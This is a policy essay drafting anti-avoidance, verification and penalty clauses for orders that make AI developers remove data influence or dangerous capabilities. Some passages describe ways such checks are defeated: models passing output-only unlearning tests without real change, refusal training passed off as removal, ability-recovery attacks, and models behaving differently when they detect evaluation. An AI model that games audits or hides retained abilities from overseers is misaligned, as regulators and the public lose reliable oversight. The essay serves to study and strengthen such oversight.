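The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) already applies an anti-circumvention rule to technology companies. The Act regulates "gatekeepers", the companies that run the largest online platforms. Article 13, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 5 - 15)* reproduces, forbids companies from splitting up their services "through contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" to stay below the size thresholds. If the European Commission suspects a company of doing this, it can demand any information it needs to find out.

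The article's fourth paragraph protects the Act's other duties. *Scare screens and dark patterns*, an analysis by the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz, reads it together with a recital under which the rules apply to a gatekeeper's practice "irrespective of its form", provided the practice is of the type that the Act prohibits. The recital doesn't mention the gatekeeper's motive.

This is a better template for AI than tax law because it treats technical design and contracts as equally capable of defeating a rule, and it lets the regulator demand information on suspicion alone. It is a weaker precedent for measuring influence, because a regulator can see how a platform treats its users but not what a model has retained. A removal mandate should therefore prohibit a result rather than a type of practice.

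### A draft anti-avoidance clause

The following would become clause 6 of the draft duty.

6. Anti-avoidance
   - Connected steps: The regulator must judge connected steps as a whole. They include training, copying, filtering, testing, licensing and transfers between companies, whether the developer took them before or after this order.
   - Data mandate: This clause applies if the steps leave the developer with the use of a material advantage from the listed data, and no reasonable person could think them a reasonable way to fulfil clause 1.
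   - Hazard mandate: This clause applies if the steps leave anyone able to get useful help with [the named activity] from a model that the developer trained, supplied or helped to build, unless the regulator has expressly permitted it. The tests and recovery budget in the schedule apply.
   - Business purpose: A business purpose does not take steps outside this clause, however well the developer has recorded it.
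   - Information: If the regulator suspects that this clause applies, it may require any information it needs to decide.
   - Result: The regulator may order whatever is just and reasonable to undo the result, including retraining, withdrawal or deletion.
   - Safeguards: The regulator must first obtain the opinion of an independent panel, and must publish its reasons. Under a hazard mandate, it may suspend supply of the model while the panel considers the case.
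   - Advance rulings: A developer may ask the regulator in advance whether planned steps comply.

The data version uses Britain's double reasonableness test because the developer deserves the benefit of the doubt when only an unfair gain is at stake. The hazard version omits the test because a model's danger doesn't depend on whether a reasonable person would have approved of the steps that produced it.

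Neither version requires proof of a bad motive, so the clause would apply to some honest developers, especially in the hazard version. But its immediate result is an order to fix the problem, and the regulator can still take motive into account when considering a penalty.

### Four hard cases

The clause gives different answers depending on what the mandate is for.

| Case | Data mandate | Hazard mandate |
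|---|---|---|
| A successor learned from the old model's outputs before its deletion | A breach if the successor keeps a material advantage, even in harmless skills | A breach only if the successor can give the dangerous help |
| Refusal training reported as removal | A breach | A breach |
| Honest retraining on licensed data restores the skill | Allowed, if the skill comes from the new data | A breach |
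| A capable version kept for declared defensive research | Usually a breach | Allowed only with express permission |

Suppose a developer expects a removal order and uses its old model to write a million answers. It trains a successor on them, deletes the old model and certifies the deletion. If the developer owns the successor, clause 4 already covers it under a data mandate. But the developer could instead give the answers to an independent company, which would train the successor and license it back. The contracts would all be genuine, and clause 4 would not apply because the developer doesn't control that company.

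Clause 6 treats the answers, the deletion and the licence as a single arrangement, as the House of Lords did with Ramsay's loans. The developer ends up roughly where it began, able to use a model with the old model's skills. Under a data mandate, this is a breach even if the successor is better only at ordinary mathematics, as long as the improvement came from the listed data. A hazard mandate covers only the dangerous ability, so if the successor can't help with a weapon even after the restoration attempts in the schedule, the developer may use it.

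Refusal training is the easiest of the four cases because clause 2 already rules out suppression alone. The general clause would matter only if the developer argued that its method was not suppression, for example because the training had changed some weights. The regulator could then look at what the model can still do, regardless of what the developer calls the method. If the developer's engineers knew that the ability remained and the company swore that it was gone, that would be evasion rather than creative compliance.

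The third developer removes the listed data's influence, then buys a lawful collection on the same subject and trains on it, and the skill returns. A data mandate should allow this, because the order's aim was to take back an unlawful advantage and the developer has now paid for a lawful one.

Some of the returning skill may come from the listed data. To check, the regulator could train the reference model on the same licensed data and compare the two models. If both reach 70%, the licensed data explains the result. If the treated model reaches 70% and the reference model only 52%, the 18-point gap probably comes from the listed data's remaining influence, which would mean the developer has used lawful data to restore an unlawful advantage. The developer could avoid this by starting again from weights that the listed data never influenced.

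The result is the opposite under a hazard mandate, because a licence for the data doesn't make a weapon less dangerous. The developer must remove the ability again or withdraw the model, even though it acted honestly.

In the fourth case, the developer openly keeps a capable version to study defences, such as detecting attacks on computer networks. The draft duty lets it keep one secured copy only for testing under the order, so defensive research needs separate permission. Under a hazard mandate, a regulator could sensibly give that permission if the copy stays secured and only named researchers use it. This would be like *Summa Holdings*, where the lawmaker had deliberately allowed what the general rule would otherwise forbid. The permission would not cover a developer that also used the copy to write training data for its public models.

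The same permission is harder to justify under a data mandate. The developer would keep benefiting from data it had no right to use, and good research wouldn't undo the harm to others. A regulator might let a university study the model if the developer gained nothing, but a company that sells security products would almost certainly gain something.

### Uncertainty, retroactivity and official discretion

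Opponents of general rules complain that nobody can know in advance what the rules forbid. The National Taxpayers Union's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* calls the American tax authority's approach "I know it when I see it". The group's foundation had filed a brief for Liberty Global, but its complaint is reasonable because American courts disagree about what "relevant" means. For AI, disagreement over the size of any retained influence would add to the uncertainty.

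The usual reply is an advance ruling, in which the authority tells a company whether a planned arrangement is acceptable. This would suit AI quite well, because few developers would be subject to removal orders and a developer planning an expensive training run has good reason to ask first. The regulator would also learn what developers were planning. British tax officials told McBarnet that they disliked ruling on hypothetical schemes but found the questions valuable for learning about the latest ideas.

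Rulings have a drawback, however. Each one shows advisers a little more precisely where the limit is, as the Accounting Standards Board's examples did. An Australian government review wanted clarity "without mapping the minefield", which McBarnet considers a restatement of the problem. A ruling on a model also depends on the developer's description of it and on current knowledge. If researchers later find an easy way to restore the ability, a ruling that promised permanent protection would cover a dangerous model. Under a hazard mandate, a ruling should therefore give only the same limited protection from penalties as passing the scheduled tests.

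Critics object that these rules are retroactive because a company acts first and learns afterwards that its conduct was abusive. Legislatures differ on whether the rules cover transactions made before they became law. Britain's rule covers only arrangements made on or after the day the Act passed. Canada's changes became law on 20 June 2024 but generally apply to transactions from the start of that year, although the new penalty is not retroactive (EY, 2024).

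The draft clause covers steps taken before the order, because otherwise a developer could build a successor model as soon as it heard of an investigation. Requiring repair in such a case can be fair without punishing the earlier conduct, because the developer still has the benefit when the order arrives. But a developer that must delete a successor worth a billion dollars will experience the order as a punishment, even if the regulator doesn't call it one. The data version's reasonableness test gives some protection to a company that trained its successor long before anyone questioned the data, while the hazard version gives such a company no protection.

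Official discretion worries critics most, because the same agency chooses its targets and decides what counts as abuse. Hani and Tebbs, two American tax lawyers, complain that the tax authority set internal safeguards on its examiners' use of the doctrine and then relaxed them, without issuing binding guidance. Tebbs worked on a brief supporting Liberty Global, but their account still suggests that the safeguards should be in the law or the order, where the regulator can't drop them on its own.

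Britain's independent panel is a safeguard of this kind. HMRC's adjustments have no effect until it has followed the procedure in the Act, and it can't make them for much of the time that the panel has the case. That delay is tolerable for tax, which HMRC can collect later, but it could be disastrous for a dangerous model, particularly if the developer is about to publish the weights. The draft clause therefore allows the regulator to suspend supply first.

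An AI panel would also be hard to staff. The people who best understand capability removal often work for the developers, have worked for them or hope to. Excluding all of them might leave a panel that is independent but unable to judge the evidence. The problem would be smaller if the panel also included university researchers and government scientists, and if members declared their interests and stood aside where necessary. It is unlikely to disappear while so few people know the subject well.

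When the regulator publishes its reasons for a decision, other developers can learn from them and critics can check whether it treats similar companies alike. But advisers would read those reasons as closely as they read Ramsay. Under a hazard mandate, an attacker could also learn from a full explanation which ability survived and how to bring it back. The regulator would have to publish its legal reasoning but share some technical evidence only with the panel and the courts, so outsiders could not fully check the decisions that matter most.

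## How a developer could be made to prove removal

To apply the anti-avoidance clause, someone has to check what a developer still has after its engineers and lawyers have finished. A sworn certificate like the ones the FTC accepted isn't enough, because the person signing it may not know whether a capability is gone. Barez and colleagues point out that the law treats deletion as something that either happened or didn't, while existing tests can only show that removal is more or less likely.

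### What the evidence cannot settle

Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that different training data can produce practically identical weights, so finished weights alone can't prove which data made them. They conclude that a developer can only substantiate a claim that it used a method designed for outside auditing and carried it out correctly. The ε–δ version of the retraining standard partly avoids this problem because it already concerns the range of models a procedure could produce, but an auditor still can't confirm compliance with it by inspecting one finished model.

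This matters much less for a hazard mandate, which applies wherever the ability came from.

Output tests have a different weakness, which is that a model can pass them without its internal representations changing. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) got image classifiers past three output-only checks this way about 97% of the time.

A badly chosen check can also fail an honest developer. Membership inference is a common test of whether a model trained on a record, based on the model's error on that record. Its usual score is the probability that it ranks a random forgotten record above a random record the model never saw. At 0.5, the test doesn't distinguish the two groups, and evaluators often take this to mean that the model has forgotten.

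Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested this score on models that really had been retrained. They fine-tuned two small language models on two collections of text, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of the records. A sound check should have scored every retrained model at about 0.5, but the averages ranged from 0.122 to 0.474. In one case, the comparison records seem to have differed in kind from the forgotten ones, and using better-matched records moved the score from 0.257 to 0.523. An inspector using the first comparison would have accused a developer that had done what the order required.

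### What each kind of access shows

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the checks researchers have proposed. An auditor can learn quite different things from a model's outputs, internal representations, weights and training records.

| What the auditor examines | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Whether the model still answers, leaks or quickly relearns the material | The developer controls the answers |
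| Internal representations | Whether the treated model processes the material differently from the original | Needs special access, and often the original model |
| Weights | How close the model is to a retrained one, sometimes with a mathematical guarantee | Heavy computation, and assumptions that large models rarely meet |
| Training records | Whether a claimed retraining can be reproduced and left out the forget set | The developer writes the records |

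For large language models, auditors mostly have to rely on outputs, because retraining a reference model is too expensive. Xue and colleagues also warn that a model can pass one check and fail another, which lets a developer report only the favorable results.

One way authors and publishers can strengthen output checks is to hide a statistical mark in their text before anyone trains on it. A model trained on that text leaves traces of the mark in its answers, and the traces should disappear if unlearning succeeds.

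Training records offer the most direct evidence about data. The developer logs the weights, the examples and the update rule at each step. An auditor then repeats a step and checks two conditions:

distance between the recorded and recomputed weights ≤ tolerance

examples used in the step ∩ forget set = ∅

The first condition is that the recorded step produces the recorded weights, within a tolerance that allows for small differences between computers. The second is that none of the examples in the step belong to the forget set. Xue and colleagues warn that a developer who controls the records can produce false ones that meet both conditions.

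Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can tie the developer's records to the computation that took place, but Xue and colleagues consider their cost a serious obstacle for large models. A cheaper precaution would be for the developer to lodge hashes of its records with the regulator during training. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file is altered, so the regulator could detect whether the developer had rewritten its records after hearing of an investigation. The records could still have been false from the start, so an auditor should also compare them with data licences, invoices and computing logs.

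Zhou and colleagues propose a check on internal representations. The check runs the original and treated models on the forgotten records and on similar records that the developer kept. It then measures which units respond, how far the internal state has moved, whether each record still has the same neighbours, and how strongly nearby records still support it. The treated model passes if at least two of these measures changed clearly more for the forgotten records than for the others.

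The check accepted 98.9% of genuine removals of whole categories and 94.9% of genuine removals of individual records. It rejected more than 99% of the deceptive models, while the output-only checks rejected at most about 5%. But these results come from image classifiers, and the check assumes that the equipment running the models reports their internal signals accurately.

The check also often passed models after incomplete removal. When Zhou and colleagues carried out only three quarters of a request, it still passed 84.2% of the models for whole categories and 64.7% for individual records. A regulator relying on it would often have approved a model that still had a quarter of the forget set in its training data. An internal change also doesn't prove that an ability is permanently gone, since the LOCUS models relearned enough to recover most of their score after their internal traces had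 nearly vanished.

An auditor with both models might also try to work out which records the developer really targeted, and compare them with its declared list. This is unreliable when the targets are rare. Gulati and Wunder give the share of correct flags as

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of records that the developer deleted, t is the share of those that the detector finds, and f is the share of other records that it flags by mistake. Suppose the developer deleted one record for every 100 it kept, and the detector finds 80% of the deleted records but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Only about 14% of its flags would be correct.

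### A draft verification clause

No single kind of evidence is enough, so the duty should combine several in an order that makes each harder to manipulate. The following would become clause 7 of the draft duty.

7. Verification
   1. Preserve: From the day it learns of an investigation, the developer must preserve the original model, its checkpoints and its training records. An independent custodian then holds the copy of the original model that clause 4 allows.
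   2. Declare: The developer must describe under oath its removal method, how it searched for the listed data, every successor model, and every version it serves.
   3. Undisclosed tests: The regulator appoints an independent auditor. The auditor chooses the test questions after the developer has submitted the treated model, and keeps them secret.
   4. Comparison: The auditor compares the treated model with a reference model. If full retraining would cost too much, the regulator may choose a smaller one.
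   5. Recovery: The auditor tries to restore the ability, up to the budget in the schedule, and reports the score at several points along the way.
   6. Version served: The auditor repeats the tests on every version that customers use, partly through ordinary customer accounts.
   7. Updates: The developer must notify the regulator before it releases an update or a successor model, and the auditor repeats the relevant tests.

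Preserving the original model comes first because nobody can recreate it exactly once it is gone. The developer makes its declaration before the tests so that it commits to an account the auditor may later contradict. If the declaration omits a successor model, for example, the regulator can pursue a false statement as well as a technical dispute.

The schedule can publish the subjects, the formats, the pass mark and the recovery budget, while the auditor keeps the individual questions secret. The developer then knows what the law requires its model to achieve, as it has a right to, but can't adjust the model to particular questions. Schools do something similar when they publish a syllabus but keep the exam questions secret.

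For the comparison in step 4, Gulati and Wunder's method measures how far the treated model has moved towards the reference model:

shift = (treated model's error − original model's error) / (reference model's error on the forget set − original model's error on the forget set)

The auditor calculates the shift once for the forget set and once for the retained data, dividing both times by the gap between the original and reference models' errors on the forget set. Suppose the error on the forget set is 2.0 for the original model, 2.5 for the reference model and 2.3 for the treated model. The shift is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, which passes because Gulati and Wunder require at least 0.5. But if treatment has raised the error on the retained data from 1.80 to 1.95, the shift there is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3. They allow no more than 0.2, so the treated model fails.

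The model must also pass a membership test that works on the reference model, and its general performance must not fall too far. Where the membership test worked, none of the three removal methods that Gulati and Wunder tried met all the conditions in any setting. Their thresholds are engineering choices for small fine-tuned models. Accepting a shift of 0.5 would be far too lenient for a data mandate, since it could leave half of the measured influence.

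They also trained a second copy on the same data with different random choices, and gave some models a routine update that deleted nothing. These controls show how much a model changes even when nothing is removed. Without them, a developer could present ordinary variation as removal, or a regulator could mistake it for a breach.

Using smaller reference models greatly reduces the compute needed. Training compute grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so a model with a tenth of the weights, trained on a tenth of the text, takes about 1% as much compute as the full one. The auditor would need two small models, one trained with the forget set and one without, which together would take about 2%.

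The drawback is that some skills appear only in large models. If neither small model can do the task, comparing them doesn't show what the forget set added to the large one. Xue and colleagues suggest retraining only parts of a model and checking whether several imperfect substitutes give the same result. That is sensible, but substitutes that share a weakness can all give the same wrong answer.

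Regulators could also favour removal methods that are easier to check. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) scores eleven methods on auditability, as well as on forgetting, retained performance and resistance to leaks.

### Keeping a model that the order condemns

A duty to preserve the original model conflicts with an order to destroy it. The conflict hardly arises when a company gives up the model and everything derived from it. But if a treated or successor model stays in use, the auditor needs the original to measure what changed and to investigate whether an undeclared model descends from it. A company that obeyed an order to destroy the original within ten days would destroy that evidence.

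One option is escrow, in which a third party holds money or property until agreed conditions are met. A custodian would hold the encrypted weights and training records, and the developer and the regulator would each have half of the key, so neither could open the files alone. Auditors would run their tests at the custodian's site and take away only the results. The custodian would destroy everything it held on a fixed date.

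The developer immediately loses the use of the model, which achieves most of the purpose of a data mandate. But someone whose photos a company took unlawfully may reasonably object to another year of storage for an audit, so the storage period should be short and the regulator should have to justify any extension.

Under a hazard mandate, the stored copy is dangerous and could attract thieves. For the worst abilities, the regulator could have the auditor run the comparison at once, keep the results and destroy the original. Auditors could then not retest the original if researchers later found a better test. Escrow is probably worth the risk of theft for a model that can write damaging software, but not for one that gives expert help with a pandemic weapon.

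### What 300 failures prove

Suppose the auditor draws 300 questions independently and at random from a large pool, and the model doesn't give useful help once. If its true success rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The upper limit on the true success rate is about 1%, because at any higher rate the auditor would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. When there are no successes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions.

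Even 1% may be too high. If customers ask the model a million such questions, the result is still consistent with up to about 10,000 useful answers. An attacker can also keep asking, and a model with a 1% success rate has about a 95% chance of helping at least once in 300 independent attempts.

The calculation also requires the trials to be independent. If the auditor asks 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the wordings of a question always succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to 9.5%.

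The limit applies only to the kind of question in the pool. Proud and Fram's treated models refused all 159 geography questions, which puts the upper limit for questions of that kind at 1.9%. Yet the same models picked the true answer about nine times in ten when it appeared in a list of options. Asking more questions in the original format would have lowered the 1.9% limit without revealing this. An auditor should therefore divide the questions among several formats and languages, and report a separate limit for each.

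### Cars that passed in the laboratory

Diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that passed its official test and failed in use. American and EU law both define a defeat device as something that reduces the effectiveness of a car's emission controls under "conditions which may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation". Both allow exceptions, such as protecting the engine from damage. Neither definition requires proof that the manufacturer meant to deceive anyone.

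In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests. The third car, from a different manufacturer, generally stayed within the limit.

The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that Volkswagen's software detected the official emissions test and ran the full emission controls only during the test. The agency said that emissions on the road were up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

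Volkswagen's conduct was evasion, but road tests also exposed something closer to creative compliance. The British government tested 37 diesel models in 2016 and found no similar software in other manufacturers' cars, but the newer models averaged about 500 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, against a laboratory limit of 80. Manufacturers said they reduced the emission controls in cooler weather to protect the engine, and engine protection was one of the exceptions in the law.

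The EU's Court of Justice rejected a broad reading of that exception in 2022. The case concerned Volkswagen cars whose controls worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C, although much of Europe is often colder. Volkswagen had introduced this range in the software update meant to correct the original fault. A regulator that tested only the first repair of an AI model could miss the same kind of problem in a later one.

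The EU began requiring an on-road test for new types of car in September 2017. It first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later 1.43 times. Diesel cars approved under the new test have generally emitted much less nitrogen oxide in real traffic than earlier ones. Even with this concession to manufacturers, the imperfect road test did more to reduce emissions than the strict laboratory test had.

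A removal order could borrow the definition and prohibit any feature that makes an ability harder to find during a test than in conditions reasonably expected in normal use. Defining the breach by its effect is even more important for AI, because a model may behave differently under test even if nobody designed it to. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, lists this "evaluation awareness" among the reasons that testing only the final version isn't enough.

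An auditor can run the equivalent of a road test by questioning the model through ordinary customer accounts and mixing the test questions with everyday requests. The auditor should test the compressed copy that customers receive, along with any document store or memory connected to it. If another company runs that store, its confirmation isn't enough because, as Xu and colleagues point out, it doesn't verify that the company removed anything. The written replies that Rite Aid had to collect are of limited value for the same reason.

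A developer can quickly change a hosted model after it passes an audit, and can serve different versions to different customers. The auditor therefore needs the right to check the live servers unannounced and compare the hash of the weights there with the hash of the version that passed.

### Auditors already inside the companies

Some AI companies have recently started to let in outside evaluators, though not to check removal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, was getting "employee-like access". METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the reports. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*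 (2026).

OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. TMTPost's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, a short Chinese news item, reports that the assessors can consult internal models, source code and training data. Access to training data would be particularly useful for checking removal.

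Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the company's control over them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

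OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also says the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the more basic objection that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which could withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms. The right to publish without a veto doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company that grants access voluntarily can still decline to renew it.

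A removal order could legally require the developer to give the auditor access until the audit ends. The regulator should choose the auditor and pay it from a fee charged to the developer, so that the auditor doesn't lose a client by writing an unwelcome report.

Redactions also need a safeguard. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. An auditor under a removal order should have to make a similar statement and be free to withhold its approval if a redaction hides something important. The regulator would see the unredacted report.

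### Cost, secrets and dangerous questions

Some of these checks take little computation. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of internal signals took 4.37 seconds on a small image classifier, although it would take far longer on a leading language model. Replaying a whole training run takes about as much computation as the run itself. Xue and colleagues suggest using low-compute output checks for less important cases and stronger evidence for the rest. An auditor could run output tests on every served version and reserve the full set of recovery tests for the main model and any version that looked suspicious.

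Sampling also reduces the work of checking training records. If 1% of the recorded steps were false, a random sample of 300 steps would include at least one false step about 95% of the time. The auditor would have a good chance of catching a careless forgery but might not recognise a skilful one.

Developers have good reason for secrecy. A competitor could learn a lot from a list of training data or a description of the removal method, and anyone who stole the weights would have the whole product. Outside auditors give thieves another target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its security spending.

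Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises, as METR does at Anthropic. But they then have to assume, as Zhou and colleagues did, that the developer's computers accurately show what the model is doing. Auditors should at least install and check the software that runs the tests. For the most contested cases, the custodian's site would be better, because neither side would control the equipment.

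The test material for a hazard mandate can be more dangerous than the trade secrets. A good set of questions and answers about making a biological weapon could help an attacker directly or serve as training data for another model. A successful recovery test would also create a working copy of the ability the order is meant to remove. Only vetted staff at a secure site should run such tests, and they should delete the restored copies as soon as they have recorded the scores.

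The auditor could use harmless stand-ins for most of the work, as Proud and Fram did with geography and Perl. These can expose a poor removal method, but they can't show that a particular weapons skill is gone. The auditor would probably run only a few tests with real hazardous material, which would prove little. If five independent recovery attempts all failed, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of such attempts would still be 45%.

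## Penalties, burden of proof and the choice of remedy

Even a thorough audit will miss some breaches, so the penalty for those the regulator catches has to make up for the rest. Suppose that keeping the influence of the listed data is worth €40 million to a developer. If G is that gain, p is the chance that the regulator catches the breach, and S is everything the developer then loses, breaking the order stops paying when

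p × S ≥ G

If p is 20%, S must be at least €200 million, because 20% of that is €40 million, which equals the gain. If better audits raise p to 50%, €80 million is enough. If the regulator can take back the gain, that amount counts towards S, so the fine could be €40 million lower in each case.

A developer that complies in letter only is harder to deter than one that hides a model, because the regulator has to discover the arrangement and then win the argument that it breaches the order. With a 20% chance of discovery and a 50% chance of winning, the probability of a penalty, p, is 10%, and the penalty, S, has to reach €400 million. On this arithmetic, compliance in letter only needs a heavier penalty than hiding a model, although most courts would probably think it less blameworthy.

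### Ceilings and daily fines

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models merely for refusing an information request, as Stan notes. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it reaches €200 million only when a provider's turnover is about €6.7 billion. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is €15 million. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine is at most €3 million, which outweighs the gain from not complying only if that gain is smaller.

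The maximum penalty depends on the company's size, even though the value of the retained influence is what tempts the company to keep it. A removal order could instead set the maximum as a multiple of the company's gain, though the regulator would then have to estimate that gain.

The law firm Faegre Drinker's briefing *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress that uses daily fines. Companies would have to be able to shut down their models and cut off dangerous users. The secretary of homeland security could fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

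The bill covers shutting models down rather than removing capabilities, but daily fines would suit a removal order well because a developer that keeps a forbidden checkpoint gains from it every day. The start date matters because if the fine runs only from the day the regulator finds the checkpoint, the developer pays nothing for the time it spent hiding it.

These sums work much better for data mandates than for hazard mandates. A developer might earn €40 million from a model whose misuse could kill thousands of people, and no fine would repair that. A small company also can't pay a fine larger than everything it owns. For dangerous abilities, the power to stop supply quickly matters more than a high maximum fine.

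### Paying less for disclosure

Tax authorities try to make avoiders disclose their schemes. Under the American economic substance doctrine, a taxpayer whose scheme fails pays a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax if they disclosed the relevant facts with their return, and 40% if they didn't. Since 2004, Britain has required promoters to report schemes that show certain warning signs, and users to put the scheme's reference number on their tax returns.

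The American discount is probably too small to persuade a company that expects to escape notice. Suppose the tax at stake is T. A company that conceals its scheme pays 1.4T if the authority successfully challenges it, and one that discloses pays 1.2T. Disclosure is cheaper only if

chance of a challenge after disclosure × 1.2 < chance of a challenge after concealment × 1.4

If the authority would challenge 20% of concealed schemes, a company gains from disclosing a scheme only if the chance of a challenge after disclosure stays below about 23%. But disclosure is meant to help officials find schemes, so it should raise the chance by much more than that. The discount makes more sense for very large companies that the authority audits anyway.

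It is hard to tell how well either system works. If promoters report fewer schemes, they may be selling fewer or hiding more, and nobody has a count of the hidden ones.

The same arithmetic applies to the developer with €40 million at stake. If it reports the retained influence, the regulator takes the advantage away and the developer is certain to lose €40 million. If it stays silent, it has a 20% chance of losing €200 million, which also averages €40 million. Any fine for disclosure would therefore make silence cheaper. A removal order should impose no fine for prompt disclosure and set the penalty for concealment well above €200 million.

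The drawback is that a creative complier can disclose a doubtful arrangement, keep the advantage if the regulator does nothing, and lose only the advantage if the regulator objects. The order should therefore state that the regulator's silence isn't approval, and the regulator needs enough staff to answer.

### Persuasion first, and where it stalls

Most regulators don't start with fines. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the best-known model in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), and the Australian Taxation Office adopted it. As McBarnet describes it, officials first show understanding and help people comply. They use legal force only against those who keep breaking the law, and having a "big stick" makes the gentle approach more persuasive.

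This approach is attractive for capability removal because engineers who expect help are more likely to report that a method has failed. The regulator needs those reports because it knows less than the developer.

McBarnet objects that the process stalls when a creative complier says it has already complied, which makes the problem one of enforceability rather than enforcement. A developer that has trained its model to refuse, and insists that this counts as removal, could stall the process at the first step while continuing to sell the model.

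The draft duty deals with that claim because under clause 2 suppression alone is not enough, but the two sides could still argue for years about whether an advantage is "material". It would help to require the regulator to issue a reasoned decision within sixty days of disputing a developer's claim. The developer would then have to obey the decision or appeal, and both sides could return to persuasion knowing what the decision requires.

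A firm can also escape a severe penalty through bankruptcy. McBarnet reports an outcry in Australia over barristers who went bankrupt owing millions of dollars in tax, with the tax office as their only creditor. The concern was that they could still enjoy assets held by their families. A developer could similarly put a model in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing else and let it go bankrupt if fined. The order should therefore make the parent company liable too.

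### Credit for good intentions

A developer facing a fine will probably point to its safety team, written removal policy and staff training. American law has often rewarded such measures. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) describes how, in fields from environmental to securities law, a company's liability is reduced or removed if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme. Under the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, a programme could count as effective even if it had failed to prevent the offence in question.

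Krawiec found little evidence that compliance programmes reduce misconduct, and growing evidence that many are "window-dressing". Companies can easily copy the outward signs of a good programme, and courts have trouble identifying imitations in hindsight. As a result, companies that profit from misconduct use these programmes to protect themselves from its consequences, and honest companies have to pay for the same expensive programmes in case an employee breaks the law.

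The article is more than twenty years old, and Krawiec accepts that most managers probably do sincerely want to obey the law. But the argument applies especially strongly to capability removal, because even experts struggle to tell whether a removal worked, and a regulator that couldn't tell would be tempted to rely on the paperwork instead.

A developer deserves credit for internal measures that the regulator can check, such as keeping accurate training logs and looking for and reporting weaknesses in its own removal method. Merely adopting a policy shouldn't reduce its fine, because that gives the regulator nothing to check.

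### Whether breaching the spirit of an order is punishable

The draft duty relies heavily on purpose, and an American case may decide how far a court can punish a company on that basis. In 2021, after a lawsuit by the video game company Epic Games, a federal judge in California ordered Apple to stop prohibiting app makers from including buttons, external links or "other calls to action" that sent customers to other ways of paying. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes Apple's response in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (2025).

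Apple had been taking a 30% commission on purchases inside apps. It then allowed outside links but charged 27% on purchases through them. On a $10 purchase inside an app, the app maker paid Apple $3. On a $10 purchase through a link, it paid Apple $2.70, plus more than 30 cents in processing fees, so it was worse off. The trial judge found no evidence that any app maker had accepted these terms.

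Apple also controlled the links. It required "buttons" to have a background that matched the page, which made them invisible, and limited the text to five templates. The links couldn't appear on the pages where customers chose what to buy. Anyone who followed one saw a full-screen warning, which staff had discussed making "scarier".

In April 2025, the judge held Apple in civil contempt, banned it from charging any commission on outside purchases, and referred the company and one of its officers for criminal investigation. The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in December 2025. It held that the invisible buttons and templates broke the letter of the order. For the other link restrictions, it assumed Apple had obeyed the letter of the order but found that the restrictions breached its "implicit command to refrain from action designed to defeat it". The order didn't mention commissions,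 but the court treated the commission as a prohibition because "prohibit" can mean to hinder severely.

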